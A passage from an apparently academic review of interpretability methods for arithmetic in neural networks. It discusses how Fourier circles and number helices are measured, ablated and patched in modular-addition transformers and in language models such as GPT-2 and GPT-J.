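adjusted by whole turns to lie between −180 and 180 degrees. The constant θ₀ allows for a rotation of the whole circle, and the experimenter chooses it to make the errors as small as possible. If E is the average size of e(n) over all p numbers, then X = 1 − E/90° is 1 for a perfect circle and close to 0 for numbers at random angles. A network with several key frequencies has one such score for each.

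With p = 7 and frequency 1, swapping 2 and 3 puts each off by 51.4 degrees, so E is 14.7 degrees and X is 0.84. Swapping 2 and 5 instead puts each off by 154.3 degrees, and X falls to 0.51. *Internal constraints for phenomenal externalists*, a paper on conscious experience, measures similarity differently, by how much of two structures one would have to delete to make the rest identical. By that measure the two swaps reduce similarity equally, because five of the seven numbers still match after either one.

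The experimenter must calculate the angles by projecting the unfiltered activations onto the plane of the circle. First filtering the activations to keep only the Fourier component at frequency k would put the numbers in perfect order around a circle or ellipse, even if the vectors were random. Projection has a weaker form of this problem, because a plane chosen to fit random vectors will make them look partly circular when the activations have about as many dimensions as there are numbers. The experimenter should therefore compare the score with one from random vectors or shuffled numbers.

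Comparisons of whole models show how much a baseline can matter. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used a standard score for the similarity of two models' internal states and found an average of 0.612 for trained language models but 0.864 for untrained ones. Without the untrained baseline, the score of 0.612 might be mistaken for a sign of shared learning. Candidate shapes also need to be compared with one another. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) used held-out examples to measure how far distances between language-model states departed from those on an ideal line, circle or set of clusters. The scores for different shapes were often close, so they needed statistical tests to choose among them.

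One can also test whether "add one" acts as a fixed rotation by measuring the turn from each n to n + 1 and checking how much these turns vary. This needs no ideal starting angle, but it can miss errors that build up. Suppose that p = 113 and k = 1, and that every turn is a tenth too large in the first half of the range and about a tenth too small in the second. Each turn is off by no more than about a third of a degree, but 56 sits nearly 18 degrees too far round, and a read-out based on evenly spaced positions would give 56 + 56 as 10 instead of 112.

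Researchers can also measure phase in a network's weights. In the networks that He and colleagues studied, each neuron's weights follow one wave over the first input, another over the second and a third over the answers. The neuron's peak is at the right answer when the two input phases add up to the output phase, which is the rule about δ and 2δ again. If the output phase is off by one place, the peak moves to a neighbouring answer. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, averaged the square of this mismatch over all neurons and found that the average generally grew with the share of false answers in the training data. Training reduces the mismatch. According to He and colleagues, it rotates each neuron's phases until they line up.

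A measure that suits one structure can fail on another. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, took pairs of numbers with the same sum and counted how often the pairs' embeddings also added up to the same vector. This worked well for ordinary addition. Numbers evenly spaced along a line score 1, random embeddings score about 0, and the accuracy predicted from the embeddings agreed closely with the networks' actual accuracy. But a perfect circle would fail on modular addition. Modulo 7, both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 equal 2, but adding the points on the circle gives vectors of length 1.80 and 0.45. These vectors point in the same direction, which is enough for a read-out that responds only to direction. Liu and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that distance might have to be defined by the differences the read-out responds to.

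### Measuring success

The obvious measures of Y are accuracy, loss and logit difference, and each can hide a real effect.

Accuracy measures only whether the right answer has the highest logit. In a network that adds with one circle of frequency 1 and keeps its read-out, either of the two swaps above leaves 27 of the 49 sums correct. Loss, however, rises from 1.18 to 1.39 when 2 and 3 change places, and to 1.97 when 2 and 5 do, because the second swap leaves the right answer much further from the peak. An experimenter who chose phase error for X and accuracy for Y would wrongly conclude that the size of the error makes no difference.

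Accuracy also doesn't measure the margin by which the right answer beats the others. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound on how this margin grows with the number of frequencies. For p = 113, if each frequency contributes a cosine of amplitude 1, the bound implies that six random frequencies have at least a 90 percent chance of putting the right answer more than 0.6 ahead of every other answer. Ablating one of several frequencies may therefore shrink the margin but leave accuracy at 100 percent.

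Low accuracy does not show that the structure is missing. Liu and Lu trained networks on addition tables in which up to 80 percent of the training answers were false. The networks memorised the false answers and did badly on new sums. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. The networks had already learned the circles, but the memorised answers had interfered with them.

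Loss reflects changes in margin, but it also responds to changes unrelated to structure. In the earlier example with three frequencies and p = 7, halving every logit changes no answer but raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.71. An ablation that only shrinks the network's output will therefore look harmful if we measure loss. Because the loss is an average, a few confident mistakes can raise it as much as a slight weakening of every answer.

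Logit difference, the right answer's logit minus a chosen rival's, is useful when an experimenter expects the network to switch between two particular answers. It leaves out all other answers, so a third can overtake both and make the network wrong without changing the difference. A single logit is even harder to interpret, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Experimenters can easily record both accuracy and loss, and disagreement between them is informative.

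### Why a Fourier spike is not enough

Researchers often detect circular structure from a spike in the Fourier spectrum, where one period has much more power than those around it. Fu and colleagues proved that power at a period is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to sort numbers by remainder. Such a classifier scores each possible remainder with a weighted sum of the embedding's entries and picks the one with the highest score.

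A linear classifier can systematically identify a number's last digit from an embedding only if the embedding has power at period 10 or its harmonics (the shorter periods that fit into 10 a whole number of times). Without that power, the numbers ending in 0 have the same average position as those ending in 1 or any other digit, so the classifier has no difference in average position to use.

For the other half of the theorem, Fu and colleagues built an embedding with only one dimension. With period 10, it places each number at

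A × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit),

so that 47 sits at 7A + 4B. The power at period 10 and its harmonics depends on A alone. When B is tiny, the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit, and a classifier can separate them. When B is large, the last digits run 0, 1, 2, up to 9 and then start again, over and over along the line. A linear classifier can cut a line into at most ten stretches, and any long stretch contains every digit about equally often. With 1,000 numbers it can get at most 10.9 percent right, although the power has not changed. An ordinary number line is a special case, with B equal to 10A. It has no spike at period 10, because nearby periods have similar power. But Fu and colleagues also plot a case with A = 5 and B = 31, in which the spike is plain and classification remains near chance.

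The same distinction appears in the trained models described earlier, where a linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer's embedding but not from the LSTM's. Fu and colleagues also trained a Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of network that carries a running memory through the text, on the same 10 billion tokens. Over the numbers 0 to 999, the transformer's probe score was 85, which corresponds to about 87 percent of last digits right, and the Gated DeltaNet's was 78. The LSTM had a larger period-10 component than the transformer, but its ratio of separation between last-digit groups to spread within them, along the best direction, was about a hundred times smaller. Adding residual connections, which let signals skip over layers, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39.

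Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer's design fixed and interfered with its training. The spectrum hardly changed under any of these interventions, but the probe scores changed.

| Change to training | Probe score for last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number can interact with another | 45.0 |
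| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw that keeps overall frequencies | about 0 |

The last row is the most informative because the spikes survive even when the numbers appear in random places. Fu and colleagues then trained the first and last of these models further on adding six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the first learned much faster. That fits the idea that separable groups help with addition, but the last model had also missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the circles.

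The LSTM's failed probe counts against a simple arrangement by last digit in its embedding, but it does not show that the network lacks the information or could not build a circle later on. The embeddings had 1,024 dimensions and there were only 1,000 numbers, so a linear classifier could normally fit whatever labels it was trained on. Fu and colleagues tested each probe on numbers left out of its training, and the LSTM's score means that what a probe learned from some numbers did not carry over to the rest. The network does not have to generalize in this way, because it was trained on all 1,000 numbers and its later layers could learn a separate response to each. Those layers are also non-linear, so they could in principle compute a circle from a number line, where the position determines the last digit exactly but no linear probe can read it.

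A successful probe would not settle the question either, because a model can contain a readable circle without using it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama has circles for weekdays and months but does not use them when it adds.

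## Removing frequencies from networks trained on modular addition

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the clock algorithm by deleting Fourier components from a trained network and measuring the loss again. The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. It received two numbers followed by an equals sign and gave its answer at the equals sign. After 40,000 passes through the training data, its loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

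### Removing frequencies from the logits

For each candidate answer, the network's logits form a 113 × 113 table with one entry for each pair of inputs. A two-dimensional Fourier transform writes this table as a sum of 12,769 components. Each component is a wave over the first input multiplied by a wave over the second, where a constant counts as a wave of frequency 0. Nanda and colleagues set chosen components to zero, converted the result back into logits and computed the loss.

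Removing any one of the five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other fifty-one did no harm. Removing everything except 40 components at the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, so the other components had been interfering slightly with the right answers.

The earlier example with p = 7 shows the effect of removing frequencies from the logits. The loss is 0.17 with all three frequencies, 0.53 after subtracting the scores for frequency 1 from the totals, and 1.18 after also subtracting those for frequency 2. Subtracting the scores for the last frequency leaves every candidate with the same score and raises the loss to 1.95, the same as for a random guess among seven answers. Accuracy stays at 100 percent until that last step. All these figures can be calculated from the table of scores without running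 a network. Nanda and colleagues had already found that a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in their network's logits, so anyone could have used that fit to estimate how removing one of the five would affect the loss.

Removing every wave in a + b from the logits would leave any network with a loss of at least 4.73 over the whole addition table. Each answer's logit, averaged over all the pairs with a given sum, would be the same for every sum, so the right answer would have no lead on average. We would therefore learn nothing about how a network adds if it fell to chance after all fifty-six frequencies were removed. The experiment is informative because removing only five of them was enough.

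A network that had memorised all 12,769 sums as a lookup table, with a logit of 20 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer, would have a loss of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, almost the same as the real network's. But its logits would contain all fifty-six frequencies in equal amounts. Removing the five key frequencies would lower the right answer's logit by only 9 percent, and the loss would stay below 0.00001. Keeping only those five would raise the loss to about 3.1, but accuracy would remain at 100 percent because the five small cosines would still all peak at the right answer. The loss after these edits therefore distinguishes the real network from a lookup table, but the accuracy after keeping only the key frequencies does not.

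The 70 percent drop in loss could count towards the upward half of requirement 2, that a better match should bring more success. Only the loss could show such an improvement, since nearly every answer was already right. But the drop is smaller than it sounds, because loss shrinks exponentially as the right answer's logit lead over its rivals grows. An extra lead of 1.2 cuts the loss by 70 percent. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ implies leads of roughly 15 to 20, so making every logit a tenth larger would have reduced the loss at least as much.

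### Editing the hidden neurons

In the next group of ablations, Nanda and colleagues changed the activations of the 512 hidden neurons. They first replaced the 433 neurons that behave much like polynomials with those polynomials. The loss rose by 3 percent, to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change.

They then kept only the parts of these polynomials that are multiples of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. A product such as cos(wa) cos(wb) is half the sum of cos(w(a + b)) and cos(w(a − b)), and the second term is useless for addition. Deleting such terms reduced the loss by 77 percent, to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸. This is better evidence for the upward half of requirement 2 than the result from the logits, because the deletion made the neurons' activations follow the circle of sums more exactly, and the output weights then acted on those activations. The lead still grew by only about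 1.5.

The last pair of ablations tested the main directions in the output weights, which map neuron activations to logits. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, account for almost all of these weights, leaving a remainder with less than 0.55 percent of their total size. Keeping only the part of the neurons' activations along these ten directions halved the loss, to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting that part and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than uniform guessing.

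This contrast follows largely from the weights. Each logit is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, plus a small contribution from a skip connection that bypasses the neurons. If the weights respond to only ten directions, removing those directions from the activations removes nearly all the information the logits have about the answer. Nanda and colleagues also tested the skip connection. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, and setting it to its mean raised the loss to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷, but neither change affected accuracy. So the network did not have a second copy of the answer in the skip connection, which was one of the worries behind requirement 1.

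Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and repeated the logit ablations.

| Network | Key frequencies | Loss, intact | Loss, key frequencies removed | Loss, all others removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
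| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The networks use different circles and do almost equally well. This fits the prediction, relevant to requirement 4, that vehicles which match the target equally well should be equally successful. But the support is weak, because training pushes every network towards the same low loss, whatever it uses to get there. Within each network, the ablations cannot separate a change in action from a loss of success, because the right answers never change.

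### Outputs and vehicles

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's criterion applies to states that a system uses. The logits are the end of the computation, apart from a fixed formula that turns them into probabilities. Removing a frequency from the logits therefore edits the network's answer. This can show that the answer consists of a few waves, but no later part of the network is affected by the change.

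Removing a frequency from the embedding moves the numbers before the network has added them, and the attention and hidden layers then operate on the altered positions. Because those layers are non-linear, the experimenter has to run the network to find the effect. The hidden neurons are an intermediate case between the embedding and the logits. The output weights read them, so they are vehicles in the required sense, but only a weighted sum separates them from the logits. Deleting a wave from the neurons therefore has nearly the same effect as deleting the corresponding wave from the logits.

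Nanda and colleagues ablated frequencies in the logits and the hidden neurons. They also traced how the attention and hidden layers transform the circles in the embedding, which is good evidence about the mechanism, but they did not intervene on those circles. Their experiments meet requirement 1 for the circle of sums, at the last point where the network uses it. They do not show how much the network's success depends on the circles that represent the two inputs.

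### Restricted and excluded loss during training

Nanda and colleagues also used the logit ablations to define two measures that they tracked through training. The restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only their constant part and the 20 components needed for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. The excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies. They computed the excluded loss on the training sums to find out how much of the network's success on those sums came from memorised answers.

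| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls with the training loss | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Continues to fall | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the memorising phase, the network already gets the training sums right without relying on the five key frequencies, and deleting them from the logits does little harm. Eight thousand passes later, the same deletion makes the network much worse on the same sums. The early result shows that deleting five frequencies does not damage correct logits in every case. As a further comparison, a network trained without weight decay never grokked, and its excluded loss never rose.

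These contrasts partly meet requirement 3. A memorising network's logits have only small components at the key frequencies, so deleting those frequencies removes much less than it does later in training. The deletion could therefore do more harm later because of how much it removes, as well as which structure it removes.

During circuit formation, the restricted loss falls as the circles grow, which also looks like the graded relation in requirement 2. But nobody intervened on the circles during this phase. Training changed them along with the memorised answers and the overall size of the weights, and Woodward's condition M3 excludes this kind of common cause.

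In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) computed both measures for 29 transformers trained on addition modulo 97 and aligned the networks by the step at which test accuracy first reached 95 percent. Over the 3,000 steps before that point, the average restricted loss fell from 2.09 to 0.12 and the average excluded loss rose from 4.8 to 16.2. The restricted loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before the 95 percent mark, and the excluded loss was halfway up about 1,030 steps before it. The circles could therefore support correct answers some time before the networks stopped relying on memorised ones, as Nanda and colleagues had also found.

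Both measures depend on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier stages of training. A low excluded loss early on shows that the network was not yet using its final frequencies, but in principle it might have been using others. Nanda and colleagues addressed this by also computing the excluded loss for each of the fifty-six frequencies separately and taking the highest value at each stage. The curves were broadly similar.

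Restricted and excluded loss also require no claim about internal states. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the same division to a task whose rule is a checkerboard pattern over a 48 × 48 grid of inputs. It uses only the network's outputs, keeping or removing the part that agrees with the checkerboard. The two losses can therefore show when a network's answers begin to follow a rule, but evidence about the vehicle has to come from elsewhere.

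The clean division between key frequencies and the rest does not hold for every operation. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, applied similar ablations to networks that subtract modulo 97 and found that these networks depended subtly on frequencies outside the main ones. Their networks for multiplication used all frequencies about equally, but may still contain circles. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying two numbers adds their places in this list (counted from 0). A network could put the numbers on a circle in that order, and the wave around the circle would spread over every frequency when plotted against the usual order. Ablating the usual frequencies one by one would then probably reveal no key frequency, because those frequencies match the structure of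 addition rather than multiplication.

### Removing frequencies from the weights

Several later experiments changed the weights. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and carries an internal state from each to the next. The task was again addition modulo 113, and the network trained on 30 percent of the sums. It relied on the frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Rangamani removed them from the last weight matrix, which turns the final state into logits.

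Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4 percent or higher. Removing them one after another gave accuracies of 100, 100, 87.3, 28.3, 6.2 and 0.885 percent, the last of which is chance. The single-removal result agrees with the p = 7 example, where the remaining frequencies were enough to keep every answer right. It also fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that losing one key frequency raises the loss considerably, because the correct answer's lead can shrink without changing accuracy. Rangamani reported only accuracy, and for only one order of removal.

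The first five removals reduce the lead of the right answer in steps without reducing similarity, so the series only seems to meet the demand for a graded effect. Each circle by itself preserves every sum modulo 113. After five removals one circle is left, and by the measure of phase error it matches addition as well as it did before. With one frequency, the nearest wrong answer is so close behind the right one that small errors elsewhere in the network can put it ahead. Accuracy fell to 6.2 percent although the remaining circle had lost none of its structure. Only the last removal took away the match, and accuracy was already low by then.

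This ablation also took place at the final linear step, so it was again close to editing the output. Rangamani also examined earlier weights but found the frequencies harder to separate there. For example, one of the main components of the embedding mixed waves of frequencies 47 and 29. Removing everything related to one frequency from these weights also weakened others, which fails requirement 3. A coarser test worked. Keeping only the twelve strongest directions of the embedding, two for each frequency, preserved 100 percent accuracy, while keeping only the remaining directions reduced it to chance.

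Mehendale and Chopra found much the same in their transformers. About eight of the 97 directions in the embedding were enough to keep 99 percent of the test accuracy, as expected if the network uses about four frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine. Keeping the same number of random directions preserved at most 12.5 percent of the accuracy. But a small set of directions is enough only once the network is trained. When they limited the embedding to 32, 24, 16 or 8 directions throughout training, 15 of 20 networks never learned to solve unseen sums.

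They also showed that an ablation that leaves accuracy intact can be misleading, because later layers may still respond to a component that isn't needed for correct answers. In a simpler network without attention, 65 of the 128 directions in the first layer were enough to keep 99 percent of the accuracy, but keeping the outputs within 10 percent of their original values took about 122. Adding random noise to the directions that seemed unnecessary reduced accuracy to 71 percent, while adding the same noise to the other directions reduced it only to 92 percent.

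*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the most systematic test on weights near the input. Its networks add modulo 31 and have two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The first layer reads the one-hot inputs directly, so its weights act as an embedding, and the non-linear layers after it can use only what the ablation leaves. The researchers ranked the fifteen frequencies by their power in these weights, kept or removed the strongest ones, and compared the results with those for the same number of frequencies chosen at random. The table gives the average test accuracy of five networks, in percent.

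| Number of frequencies | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest | 23 | 57 | 86 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep random ones | 10 | 21 | 40 | 58 | 76 | 90 |
| Remove the strongest | 83 | 44 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove random ones | 94 | 83 | 62 | 44 | 27 | 13 |

Chance accuracy is 3.2 percent. In every network, and for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14, keeping the strongest frequencies gave higher accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. This is clear evidence for requirement 1, since the ablation changes a vehicle that later layers read.

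The random control is a step towards requirement 3, but it matches only the number of frequencies removed, not their size. The strongest frequencies make up more of the weights by definition, so removing them also shrinks the next layer's input more. A second set of networks in the same experiment strengthens this concern. A change to the training rule had spread their circuits over more neurons, and their dependence was also spread over more frequencies. Removing the four strongest frequencies left these networks with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 44 percent for the ordinary networks. Harm seems to grow with the share of the signal removed, which would happen whether or not the circular arrangement mattered.

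### Retention and removal in hidden activations

Riemenschneider and Frank ran retention and removal tests on the hidden neurons of their bilingual networks, using twenty networks for each of five combinations of tasks. They included only networks that scored at least 98 percent on every task. For each language and task, they chose the five frequencies with the most power in a + b, or in a − b for subtraction. In the retention test, they kept only each neuron's mean and a cosine and sine at each of these frequencies, which reduced 12,769 numbers per neuron to 11. In the removal test, they removed only those waves from each neuron.

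Networks trained only on addition still got every sum right after retention, and their accuracy fell by 99.2 percentage points after removal. Accuracy after retention was lowest, averaging 94.1 percent, in networks that had also learned to pick the larger of two numbers. Removal lowered accuracy by at least 96.1 points in every network. These results extend those of Nanda and colleagues to many more networks and to subtraction. The intervention is still one weighted sum away from the logits, so it again can discriminate because it involves so few frequencies.

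Another of their ablations changes the input to the hidden neurons. Riemenschneider and Frank averaged the network's states at this point for each answer and found the eight directions along which these averages differ most. They then replaced the part of the state that lies along these directions with its mean. In networks trained only on addition, this lowered accuracy by 95.8 points. Doing the same with eight random directions lowered it by 0.1 points, as did using the eight directions from another network that had learned the same task. Those directions were essential in the network they came from, so the second control shows that ablating directions one network needs for addition doesn't necessarily make another fail.

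Neither control removes as much as the main ablation. The state has 128 dimensions, so eight random directions contain on average a sixteenth of its variation, while the chosen directions contain most of the differences between answers. Even so, random deletions can do considerable damage. In the networks that had also learned to pick the larger number, removing eight random directions caused drops of 10.0 points before the hidden neurons and 23.4 points at the final state. Removing more of the chosen directions caused larger drops. With directions estimated from the other language, the drop was 29.6 points for two directions, 60.1 for four and 92.8 for eight. Riemenschneider and Frank warn against treating this as a scale, because a larger set removes more of the state whatever its structure.

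The two languages also show why such deletions cannot meet requirement 5. Their states for the same answer point in unrelated directions within nearly the same subspace. Deleting the subspace estimated from one language ruined addition in the other, with a drop of 98.9 points at the final state. The deletion harmed the arrangements in both languages because it erased nearly all the differences between answers in that subspace. It would do the same harm if the later layers treated the 113 positions as separate labels and ignored their order.

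## Removing and replacing the number helix in language models

In the small networks, most ablations were one step from the logits, and simple calculation could predict much of their effect. Language models have dozens of layers, so an experimenter can change a number's representation near the input, with almost all of the computation still to run.

A transformer has a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Every attention layer and every MLP layer (a layer of hidden neurons) adds its output to this vector. The vector's value at a given position and layer is the model's state there. The output weights turn the final state at the last position into logits.

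### Filtering frequencies out of GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The numbers to be added ranged from 0 to 260, and the fine-tuned model answered 99.74 percent of unseen questions correctly.

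For each layer, Zhou and colleagues calculated what its output would add to the logits of the numbers 0 to 520 and split this contribution into waves. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near the right answer, which requires waves with long periods. Others raised the logits of every number with the right remainder, such as all even numbers when the answer was 108, which requires short periods, mainly 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They set the boundary between long and short at a period of 10.4 and built one filter to remove the waves on each side. Each filter replaces a layer's output with the nearest vector that contributes none of those waves to the logits. The table gives accuracy in percent after filtering, with the loss in brackets. The unfiltered model had a loss of 0.0073.

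| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.12 (0.035) | 35.89 (2.140) | 5.94 (4.084) |
| Short periods | 78.36 (0.594) | 98.10 (0.121) | 27.08 (1.860) |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly determine its remainder. They also wrote that performance is unaffected by removing long periods from the attention layers or short periods from the MLP layers, but the first filter multiplied the loss by about five and the second by about seventeen. The two roles are also less separate than their conclusion suggests. Removing long periods from the attention layers lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points in the intact model, but by 30 points when long periods have already been removed from the MLP layers. Each kind of layer can partly compensate for the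 other, so neither figure alone measures what the attention layers contribute.

The errors are more informative than the accuracies. After removing long-period waves from the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. After removing short-period waves from the attention layers, the answers were off by less than 6. General damage would be unlikely to produce two such different patterns, each of which fits the waves removed. The harm also does not depend only on the number of waves removed. The short-period group contains more than four times as many waves as the long-period group, yet removing it from the MLP layers did little damage.

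These filters still depend on the output weights, because they remove whatever a layer would add directly to the logits. Later layers also receive the filtered outputs, so the experiment affects more than the final answer, but it doesn't change the representation of the two input numbers. To test the role of that representation, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, on the sums. It reached only 53.95 percent accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100 percent in all five runs when they gave it a pre-trained model's embeddings and kept these fixed. Those embeddings contain the short-period waves, but they also contain other information that the earlier model had learned about words and numbers.

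*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes built from sine and cosine waves to read numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several models, though OLMo 2 32B did not follow the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) applied similar probes to long numbers that a model splits into several tokens. From the state at the last token, the probes recovered the preceding piece of the number with 99 percent accuracy. Fu and colleagues, a group that includes everyone who wrote the GPT-2 study, have since listed that study among those that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra, an inference they now consider unreliable. This criticism applies more to the spectra than to the filters.

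### Fitting a helix to the numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They did most of their analysis on GPT-J, whose MLP layers are simpler than Llama's.

GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 360, taken after its first layer, have clear Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The main direction of variation among the states for 0 to 99 runs almost straight from small numbers to large. To describe both features at once, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the state for a number a is

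state(a) = C × B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100).

Each of the nine columns of the matrix C is a direction in the model's activations, and the corresponding entry of B(a) sets how far the state lies along it. For a = 37, the entries for period 2 are −1 and 0, those for period 5 are −0.81 and 0.59, and those for period 10 are −0.31 and −0.95. The number 17 has the same six values, so it differs from 37 only in the first entry, which is the number itself, and the two entries for period 100. One of the period 2 entries, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number a, so only the other eight entries contribute.

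Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. They included 100 because its component was large and because we write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They therefore treated the Fourier analysis as preliminary and relied on interventions to show which periods matter.

Fitting the helix means finding C. These models process text from left to right, so the state at the first number cannot depend on the second, and each layer has only 100 different states to fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the states to 100 dimensions, enough to keep all the differences between them, found C by linear regression, and converted the result back to the model's full width (4,096 dimensions in GPT-J). They repeated this for every combination of one to four periods.

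A helix fitted this way might describe only the points it was fitted to. To test this, they fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected the missing numbers onto it. These landed roughly where they should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

### Replacing the state with the fitted helix

The patching test repeats the earlier example, in which the experimenter inserts the state for 23 into a run on 71 + 45 and measures how far the logit for 68 rises. This time the inserted state comes from the formula, so nothing outside the helix remains at that position and layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only prompts that the model answers correctly.

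They compared the helix with four alternatives. The first is the model's real state for 23, which shows how much any replacement could be expected to achieve. The second keeps only the first nine principal components of the real state, the directions along which the states vary most. The third is a fit with the circles but without the linear term, and the fourth is a fit with the powers of a from a to a⁹. They also tried other tasks, and GPT-J scores at least 80 percent on each. The table shows the rise at the best layer for each method.

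| Task | Real state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

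For addition, the helix achieves 86 percent of the effect of the real state, the circles without the line 82 percent, and the polynomial only 37 percent. The polynomial can change direction at most eight times between 0 and 99, while a wave of period 10 does so about twenty times, so the polynomial captures little beyond a number's rough size.

The comparison with principal components is the most informative. Nine principal components reproduce a set of states with the smallest squared error possible for any nine directions, so the helix cannot reproduce the real states more closely. Yet it restores more of the answer, which closeness to the real states can't explain. The helix must capture the differences between numbers that later layers use for adding, and leave out larger differences that matter less.

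Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix to 80 percent of the numbers and patched in calculated states for the rest. The helix still did better than the principal components, and the method also worked on the second number in the sum. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect.

Their "logit difference" compares one answer's logit across two runs, not the right answer's logit with a rival's in the same run, so a patch that raised every logit equally would score well without changing any answer. The failure of the shuffled helix makes it unlikely that such a uniform increase explains the result, but the table does not show how often the patched model answered 68.

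The helix trails the principal components on three tasks: division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that the states contain further structure, which the model uses for other purposes. The prompts support this interpretation. The first five tasks use identical text up to and including the number a, so GPT-J must be in the same state at that point, and later layers must take different information from it for each task. In solving x − a = 0, the answer is a itself, yet the helix recovers only 68 percent of the effect, less than for addition. To repeat a number, the model seems to use information outside the helix about which number it is.

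### Removing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran the opposite test on GPT-J. They deleted only the part of the state that lies along the helix directions. This harmed addition about as much as deleting the entire state at that layer.

Removal tests whether the helix is necessary. Replacement tests whether it is sufficient at one position, with the second number and all later layers intact. Removal can do harm merely because it leaves later layers with a state unlike any in training. Replacement is less open to this objection, because general damage would not produce a particular right answer. However, replacement could succeed even if the model normally relied on some other copy of the number, in which case removal would do little harm. Together, the two results are good evidence that GPT-J adds using information in the helix directions.

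As in the small networks, removing the helix would be more convincing if it were compared with a control of equal size. The control would delete directions that contain as much of the variation between numbers as the helix does but have no circular structure.

### From two helices to one answer

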